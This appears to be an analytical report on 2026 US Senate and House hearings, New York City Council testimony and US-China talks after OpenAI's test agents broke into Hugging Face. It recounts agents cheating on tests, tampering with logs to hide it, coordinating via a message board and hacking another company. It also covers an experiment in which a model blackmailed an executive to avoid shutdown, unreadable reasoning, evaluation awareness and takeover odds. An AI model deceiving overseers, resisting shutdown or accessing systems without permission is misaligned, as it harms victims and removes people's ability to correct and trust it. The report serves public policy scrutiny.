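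Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored the national security problems. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that their constituents expected them, not the companies, to provide protection.

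Crane's question could cover war, hacking and runaway machines, and AP reports no attempt to separate them. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had nearly the opposite worry, that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it judged the action immoral. If the developer had trained the model to refuse, the developer would still be in control, rather than the military. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

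The title and witness list of a session don't fully determine what members discuss. Members can stray further from the topic at a roundtable than at a formal hearing, and AP describes each of them voicing worries in turn. They also had news to discuss, because Anthropic had recently announced a model called Mythos and limited it to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Budd's witnesses had testified before that announcement. The two sessions were in different chambers and had different formats, so nobody can say how much the news mattered and how much the looser rules did. A member raised the subject in April, while in March a senator would have had to go beyond the hearing's stated purpose to raise it.

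Sanders's panel later that month focused on loss of control, and the speakers discussed both the odds of catastrophe and how control might fail. According to Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), David Krueger said the danger comes less from chatbots than from agents, which have goals and act for long periods without supervision. If an agent's goals differ from what people intended, it may choose strategies that people do not foresee or detect. Krueger added that researchers have no reliable way to give a system the right goals, or to tell when they have failed to do so.

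Software wrote that account, and it needs checking against the recording. For example, it lists the panel under the Senate's health and labour committee, though Sanders held it as his own event. One speaker described an experiment in which an AI searched a company's email, discovered an executive's affair and used it as leverage to avoid shutdown. This sounds like a test that Anthropic published in 2025, in which the company and the executive were fictional and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A senator would need to know that the test is decent evidence that a model can work out how to blackmail someone without instructions, but poor evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

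The last of these sessions, on 11 June 2026, was titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance" (AI Now Institute, 2026) and was mostly about money. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the committee, spoke of extraordinary risks, by which she meant electricity bills, layoffs, the sale of advanced chips to China and a financial crash if AI companies could not repay their debts. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had declined her invitation.

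Warren asked each witness whether they would support a government bailout of AI companies. Myers West opposed one, Rinehart answered "Goodness no", and the other two hedged. The Senate Banking Committee minority's press release, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), does not mention loss of control, but it covers only Warren's part of the hearing. The break-in at Hugging Face became public five weeks later.

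## What did lawmakers and witnesses say after the Hugging Face incident?

The break-in came up at a Senate hearing on telephone and data networks on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility. The Commerce Committee's telecommunications subcommittee had met to discuss "Intelligent Networks". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the full committee, reminded the witnesses of OpenAI's disclosure "last week", according to the committee's transcript of her questions, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026).

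Cantwell asked about the break-in as part of one long question that also covered engineered viruses, uranium enrichment, triggers for nuclear bombs and software that "writes itself, goes and attacks systems". Most of these are examples of misuse, and Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, also answered mostly about misuse. He wanted the government to harden critical infrastructure, have its own biologists and nuclear weapons experts test models before companies deploy them, and examine every step between a model's advice and a weapon, such as access to biological agents. Cantwell agreed that companies should not certify themselves, and said self-certification had worked badly in aviation.

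Testing before deployment would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents attacked while the company was still testing them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before release, while outsiders have often seen only the finished model. Ramzanali's proposal suits Cantwell's worry about weapons better than her worry about runaway agents.

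In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy. According to a news report that Lieu's office reposted, the bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the report explains as a risky action by an AI model that the developer did not intend. That definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, since it does not require that regaining control be difficult. The Hugging Face incident would probably qualify. But OpenAI stopped the test runs itself once it understood what was happening, so an order would have helped only if officials had known about the agents before the company's leaders did.

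### September: letters and a closed briefing

By early September, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. Until then, the pressure had come from Democrats and state law officers, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

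In his letter to Sam Altman, Hawley drew on posts in which Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone. He also asked what would happen if agents hacked into banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure, and finally, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", as Kapko reported in CyberScoop.

Bernie Sanders wanted senators to use his closed briefing on 16 September to discuss the incident and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", according to The Next Web. The programme included Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

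Without a transcript, Cotra's published writing is the best guide to what she could have told senators. According to Platformer, she wrote that the investigation had changed her understanding of the attack. It had involved more agents and more message boards than people knew, and some agents had volunteered to end their runs early to benefit others. The last detail matters for control because a company that expects each agent to pursue its own score has little reason to watch for agents that cooperate to their own detriment.

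### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley held a public hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee notice, *Rogue AI*, 2026). It took place in the subcommittee he chairs, which deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The five witnesses, who testified under oath, were Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems.

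Altman did not attend the hearing, which left OpenAI unrepresented. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the invitation had arrived only on Friday, five days before the hearing, and that OpenAI had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of Congress. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings leave no public record, so people reading about the hearing have only others' descriptions of OpenAI's conduct and no answer from the company under oath.

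In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days hiding this by tampering with logs and disguising how they had finished their tasks. According to Liu, he called the break-in at Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of a much bigger aim. On this account, the agents wanted high scores without anyone finding out how they got them, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

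Painter also said that agents can finish tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

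Hobbhahn spoke about scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines scheming models as those that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals" while hiding their abilities and intentions. Hobbhahn compared such a model to an insider threat, like an employee who appears helpful while working against the company.

The hearing's most quoted exchange was about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read it, or have software read it, to catch bad intentions early. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that this had already happened a year earlier.

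He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning, researchers had observed the year before, was partly not in English and not fully understandable to people. His answer is correct for that model, but a senator could easily have taken it to mean that nobody can read any model's reasoning any more, which would be an overstatement. Asked how anyone could monitor such systems, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to translate the reasoning, but he called that "very brittle" because people would then have to trust the translator.

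Hobbhahn's main recommendation was a legal requirement for "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outside researchers have the same access as employees and test models throughout development. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also wanted monitoring and control measures that prevent harm, AI reasoning that people can read, and a more predictable science of training. Hobbhahn has an interest in the recommendation, because Apollo sells testing expertise and had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. It still fits the incident, which arose well before release, and Dario Amodei had proposed much the same thing.

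**Kokotajlo on automated research.** Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, spent most of his five minutes on the future. He said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies have begun training AI to do the rest of the research. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they did, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger than the roughly one thousand agents behind the July attack. People who now act like managers of AI employees would become more like the board of a company staffed only by AIs, and would rely on AI-written explanations to know what was going on.

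He gave three reasons why people would notice misalignment less often in future. Models increasingly detect when researchers are evaluating them, as Dan Selsam had argued, so tests will soon reveal almost nothing. Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. They are also becoming better than people at hacking, which would help them destroy evidence of misalignment.

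The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was far more transparency. He said there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. According to LaCasse, he wanted companies to disclose to third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control.

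The second was to limit the computing power that companies use to develop AI. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for this. If the share fell to 10%, for example, research automation would slow down and companies could use the rest for safety research or for serving customers more cheaply. A regulator would have to separate safety research from ordinary AI research, which is hard when the same experiment can serve both. But Kokotajlo also suggested testing whether the companies are really pacing frontier AI development, in which case measured progress towards automated research should slow at both. This test requires companies to disclose their measurements, so the recommendation depends on the first.

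Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's physical equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

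This was misuse, since a person chose the target, but a default password would help a runaway agent just as much. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. He asked Congress to update the law on sharing information about cyberattacks and to give operators a clearer federal contact during one. Dragos sells this kind of protection, but a senator could act on Gaudette's advice without deciding whether Kokotajlo's forecasts are right.

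### Who should pay?

Ohm told the subcommittee that some existing law applies when an agent does damage. Victims can bring state negligence and product-liability claims, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal hacking law fits less well because prosecutors may have to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

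Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that victims could sue developers and deployers over a cyberattack by an AI agent. For the gravest harms he wanted strict liability, under which a victim must prove that the agent caused the harm but not that the company was careless. According to Liu's report, those harms are physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. The agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so strict liability might not apply to the case that prompted the hearing, though Ohm's change to the hacking law would.

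Hawley's slogan, "If you break it, you pay for it," describes strict liability, but his bill would set a weaker standard. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he planned to introduce with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make companies liable for designing agents in a "reckless" way and users liable for deploying them that way. Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

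The plan's criminal provisions fit the July incident more closely. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, prosecutors could charge a company that knows its agents are capable of crimes and fails to create reasonable safeguards. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, so a prosecutor would have little trouble showing that the company knew what they were capable of. A court would have to decide whether the sealed-off test environment was a reasonable safeguard.

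Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train models. That is plausible for the cases he described, such as an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Liability would be a much weaker deterrent for the largest disasters, because no one could sue after human extinction and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

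Hawley also rejected the antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate. "No to them colluding any further," he said. Amodei and Pacing the Frontier argue that no company can realistically slow down alone. Hawley's approach solves that problem only if each company fears its own agents' mistakes enough to slow down without its rivals. Otherwise, the race would continue, and his plan would forbid the coordination that the companies proposed as a way to slow it.

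A court may consider some of these issues before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

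The other senators did not agree on a remedy. Richard Blumenthal promoted a separate bill with Hawley for a Department of Energy testing programme to evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", a category that includes loss of control, enemies turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. With so broad a remit, the programme might spend little time on loss of control. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public and said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting, while Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, both Republicans, repeatedly raised competition with China.

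At the White House the day before the hearing, company executives had signed voluntary safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal answered that a company could simply decide to stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### New York City

Five days later the New York City Council held its own hearing and subpoenaed witnesses, which Hawley had not done with Altman. Speaker Julie Menin convened all 51 members as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022, to examine 10 bills on AI. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, who both testified remotely. Coxon came voluntarily.

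Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath. SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it. The council got more testimony by subpoena than the Senate got from Hawley's invitation, but the companies mostly sent policy staff, who can explain a company's position better than they can account for decisions they did not make.

Coxon now thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He gave no probability for extinction and no date for either. This went further than his resignation post, where he wrote that people building AI believed it "could" kill everyone.

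He also said that he was trying to "automate" himself at the end of his time at Anthropic, and that AI now writes most of the code at these companies. "And people do not check it that carefully anymore," he said, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). This is first-hand testimony about shrinking human supervision, and it would deserve attention even from a council member who dismissed the forecast.

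Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", but most of his testimony was about trying to change Google from the inside. He opposed a Google contract with the Pentagon that, he said, had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives. By Turner's account, Google signed before they had finished evaluating the proposals. People would control the military uses in question, so the episode is poor evidence for a takeover, but it suggests that safety staff can lose an argument inside a company when a deal is pending.

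Kokotajlo repeated much of what he had told the Senate and added that it took "days for OpenAI to find out" about the attack. This is consistent with the TechSpot report on the incident, which dates the attackers' recorded actions at Hugging Face to between 9 and 13 July. But an internal OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' messages in late May, so the delay for the message board was more than a month.

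Menin pressed the companies to quantify the worst case, and none did. She then raised Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, said that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Dwyer did not answer Menin's question about which smaller harms the public should accept.

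Dwyer was also asked about whistleblowers. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She told the council that she wasn't involved in the decision and didn't know whether they were fired for that reason, but that OpenAI had "strong internal policies" against retaliation, Dugan reported in the same newspaper. Testing that claim would require details of the firings, which an OpenAI witness involved in the decision might have had to give under oath. One of the city's bills would protect whistleblowers, and another would set up a city-run kill switch. Google's representative, Alice Friend, preferred a comprehensive federal framework, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

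### November: more letters, and plans for hearings

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the White House on 18 November that AI was exposing software weaknesses faster than defenders could fix them. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) lists their examples: flaws that AI found in the PHP programming language, rogue AI that disrupted banking services, data breaches at Japanese companies, and a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without permission.

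These events are very different. Researchers reported the PHP flaws so that developers could fix them, and people may well have ordered the Japanese breaches. Grouping them makes sense if the aim is better defence, because patching a server makes it harder for either a criminal or a runaway agent to break in. But the list is weak evidence of how often AI acts without orders. Another reason for caution came that week, when the top homeland security official said that ageing computers, not cyberattacks, had caused recent outages affecting air travel and a large bank.

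Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, began planning AI safety hearings for the new Congress after the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tried at her request to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four gave harmful information within 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan is concerned about a "bad actor" using AI to plan an attack, so hearings based on this report could easily overlook loss of control.

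Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the midterm elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so from January they will chair the committees in both chambers and choose the subjects of hearings. Hawley, who did more than any other Republican to put runaway agents on a hearing agenda, will lose his chairmanship.

### One incident, four frames

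Lawmakers described the same break-in as four different kinds of problem.

| Frame | Lawmakers | Remedy they discussed | Likely effect on a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Hawley, Murphy | Civil and criminal penalties | A stronger claim for the victim afterwards |
| Homeland security | Lieu, Moran, Cantwell, Rounds | Shutdown orders, federal tests, better defences | Little effect on the agents until someone notices them, though better defences might block them |
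| Secrecy | Kim, Moody | Incident reporting | Perhaps earlier discovery, if staff had to report the signs they saw in May |
| Extinction or catastrophe | Sanders, Menin | For Menin, a kill switch and whistleblower protection | Safer conditions for staff who speak up |

The important fact for Hawley is that one company's product broke into another company's property. For Kim, it is how many similar events were never made public. For Sanders, it is that agents hid from the people in charge of them, because more capable agents might do this in a way that nobody could undo.

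Senators can adopt Hawley's framing without having an opinion on extinction. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he complained about "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". His framing allowed an alliance with Democrats such as Murphy, but it also meant that the more serious a witness's warning was, the less the proposed law addressed it.

### Which forecasts does the evidence support?

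The witnesses discussed both what the agents had done and what future systems might do, sometimes in the same sentence. The incident supports some of their forecasts much more than others.

The best-supported claim is that agents will go on deceiving their developers and breaking out of tests. In May 2026, before the break-in, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including escapes, invented results and attempts to hide what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and information to that study. The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI. However, the count is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is, because it depends on what the companies recorded and chose to share.

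There is good evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but much less evidence for when that research will be fully automated. Hobbhahn told the senators that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, close to Kokotajlo's estimate of even odds by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn points out that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development, up from under 1% in February. He adds that Claude's best result at speeding up the code for training a small model rose from 3 times faster in May 2025 to 52 times faster in April 2026. He also cites an unreleased OpenAI model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, with a computer-checked proof.

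Speeding up code and producing a checked proof are tasks with clear right answers. Choosing which experiments are worth running is more open-ended, and sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor expect slower progress there. The 26% is Anthropic's own estimate and covers work under human supervision. A straight line through those two figures would reach 100% during 2028, but nobody knows whether the last part of the job is as easy to automate as the first.

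Kokotajlo's claim that tests will soon reveal almost nothing has partial support. The agents in the July attack had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, yet they formed a swarm. This could mean that they recognised the tests and behaved well because of it. It could also mean that the tests never covered a situation with a thousand agents and a shared message board. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing several agents at once adds many more sources of variation and called it "a mess". Better tests would help if the second explanation is right, but if the first is right, they could make the results look more reassuring than they should.

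The fear that a more capable swarm could go unnoticed until too late rests partly on an organisational failure that a company could fix. Staff saw warning signs in May, but the leaders who needed to know were not told. OpenAI has since paused some training and promised to monitor the reasoning of its advanced models. It also reported that its normal safeguards make the models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure, though this may not hold outside its own tests. But OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in July to see what the models could do, and evaluators will want to do that again with stronger models.

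Coxon's "more likely than not" and Turner's "one in three" have the least direct support. The July attack is evidence that agents will sometimes deceive people and cooperate against them, which a takeover would require. But OpenAI stopped the agents, so the attack is not evidence that people would be unable to stop them. For a takeover to follow, research would have to be automated, the bad tendencies would have to survive better training, and supervision would have to weaken as Coxon describes. There is evidence for each step, though it is uneven, and neither man gave the New York council a calculation deriving his estimate from it.

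## How do governments weigh the risk against international competition?

Several senators who took the Hugging Face incident seriously were still reluctant to slow AI development. At the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September 2026, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", Liu reported, because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but did not want to halt development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

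The Trump administration had taken the same position three weeks earlier. On the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Ted Cruz had made a similar case in 2025 after the Commerce Committee hearing with Sam Altman, predicting in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that "the winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily".

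### Is it true that the United States can't slow down?

The argument holds only if four things are true:

1. China will keep going at full speed whatever the United States does.
2. Slowing down would cost the United States its lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger that slowing down would reduce.
4. The two countries can't slow down together.

Ernst and Bessent both stated as fact that China will keep going. Senator Ruben Gallego challenged them at the September hearing, asking why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy in their very controlled economic environment".

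Gallego's point is a good answer to people who think Beijing doesn't care about control, but a weaker answer to Ernst, because a government can want obedient AI and also want it quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that wants control may also fail to get it, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face against its wishes.

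Whether the United States would lose its lead in a slowdown depends on how big the lead is and how long the slowdown lasts. Altman told Cruz in 2025 that the United States was ahead but that China was not far behind. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States led China by a wide margin, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" as it tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

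If the lead is that large, a slowdown of a few months would not end it. But chips and models are different, and a country with worse chips can make up some of the difference by using more of them or renting better ones abroad. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. If these curbs work, American companies will gain time they could spend on safety. Bessent instead wants to move fast to protect the lead, which he considers the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks.

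Cruz compared the United States with Europe to argue that caution hurts the economy. He said the two economies were about the same size when Bill Clinton chose light regulation of the internet, and that the American economy is now 50% larger. But he also credited the shale gas boom, which had nothing to do with internet rules. And nobody in the 1990s worried that the internet would escape from the companies building it, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a country would lose by delaying a dangerous model.

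On his podcast, Cruz asked Elon Musk about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk put it at 20% within a decade. Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese."

This assumes that robots built in America would stay on America's side. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a system that has escaped control as outside anyone's control, so it doesn't matter much who built it. If Alex Turner's one-in-three odds of an AI takeover are anywhere near right, a misaligned AI is itself an adversary, and racing China to build it would help that adversary. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has described how such a system might sustain itself, as a "self-sovereign" agent that would earn money, buy its own computing power and spread across networks, much like a company with no people in it.

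A Chinese lead could do great harm even without any loss of control, if Beijing used obedient AI to dominate other countries. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, as Yann LeCun does, has good reason to worry more about Chinese dominance. The argument from competition therefore depends on how likely a takeover is, which experts dispute.

**Could both countries slow down together?** A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that the United States and China each choose to race or to slow down. Having the lead is worth 1 point to a country, and being behind costs it 1 point. Loss of control costs each country 20 points, whichever of them caused it. The chance of loss of control is zero if both slow down, 10% if one of them races and 12% if both do. All these numbers are invented. The scores for the United States would be:

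| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 0 | −3 |
| **United States races** | −1 | −2.4 |

For instance, if only the United States races, it gains 1 point for the lead and loses 2 (10% of 20) for the risk, leaving a net score of −1.

Ernst and Bessent are right that if China races, the United States does better by racing too. Slowing down alone would give up the lead and hardly reduce the danger. But if China slows down, the United States does better by slowing down as well, and the same is true for China. Each country would then want to keep an agreement as long as it was confident that the other was keeping it.

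If the risk is about 2% instead of 10%, racing becomes the better choice for each country whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and each side would be tempted to cheat on an agreement. If the risk stays at 10% but falling behind is as bad as losing control, as Bessent's "nothing else matters" suggests, each country would still do better by keeping an agreement that the other kept. But being cheated would harm it far more, so it would need to be much more confident that the other would comply. The model leaves out a lot, including the companies, which have their own reasons to race, and the possibility that one country is more careless than the other. But it shows that "China won't pause" is an argument against slowing down *alone*.

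Dario Amodei's plan from September 2026 ends with such an agreement, including some way to verify it. Verification would be difficult. Inspectors could find and count the large data centres needed to train the most capable models, but they would also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a more dangerous model, run safety tests or answer customers' questions. Reliable ways to check this from outside don't exist yet, which is why Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support building them. The two countries therefore can't yet slow down together and verify it, which is a reason to work on verification.

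Some company leaders have also become less willing to accept the race as a given. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, Axios reported. His main fear was what the companies might build, while Bessent, discussing the same race that week, was mainly worried about who would build it first.

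### What has China said?

Chinese officials have talked about human control more often than American officials have. President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, four days before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. He said that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to recognise the role of the United Nations.

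The remark about national security is most likely aimed at American restrictions on chips. Xi also encouraged open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with constant human control because developers can't recall a model once other people have downloaded it. He did not explain how he would reconcile them.

In Washington on 24 September, Xi told Trump that their countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also wanted them to keep AI under human control and prevent its misuse. Xinhua is a state news agency, so its reports are good evidence of what Beijing wants other countries to hear, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies do in their laboratories.

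Chinese academics have made a similar case. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that AI risks could become reality if they aren't managed properly, that no country would be immune, and that preventing them may matter more than the rivalry between China and the United States. It cites the American columnist Thomas Friedman in support. The two Chinese experts on Senator Sanders's April panel also took warnings like Geoffrey Hinton's seriously. These examples suggest that some experts in China take loss of control seriously, but they don't show that Beijing would accept inspections.

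### Two accounts of the same talks

The United States and China have agreed several times to talk about AI. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. That promise was fairly easy to make because it didn't require either country to build anything more slowly. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.

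In September, in Washington, the United States and China added a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese side kept writing "AI", and Al Bayan reported that a spokesperson said only that China respected the Americans' wording.

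The channel's name could cause confusion in a crisis. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI. An official who didn't know this could conclude that the channel was only for future AI.

The White House gave no date for opening the US-China channel for AI incidents, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital, Beijing might use the channel, treat the break-in as an ordinary crime, or not know about it. A government can't report something that its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI's leaders didn't know about their own agents' message board for weeks.

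CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair, since a channel can work without either government trusting the other and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

Trump came away with a different view of China's aims, telling reporters that Beijing was trying to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan. He might be right that China would gain from an American slowdown, but a country that is behind would also gain less from a race it expects to lose. Beijing's interest in limits is therefore a reason to think it might accept some itself, if they applied to both countries.

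The two accounts diverged further after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should improve their coordination on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the two sides agreed, and mentions no agreement on military AI.

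The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported at the time that the White House had not issued its own account of the meeting.

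Bessent may well be describing something Xi said in the room. His version is narrower than Xi's because it covers only military decisions, but more specific because it presents the principle as a joint commitment. Without a text, neither government could hold the other to it. Bessent's two phrases also differ in meaning, since "any" decision includes many that are not "major".

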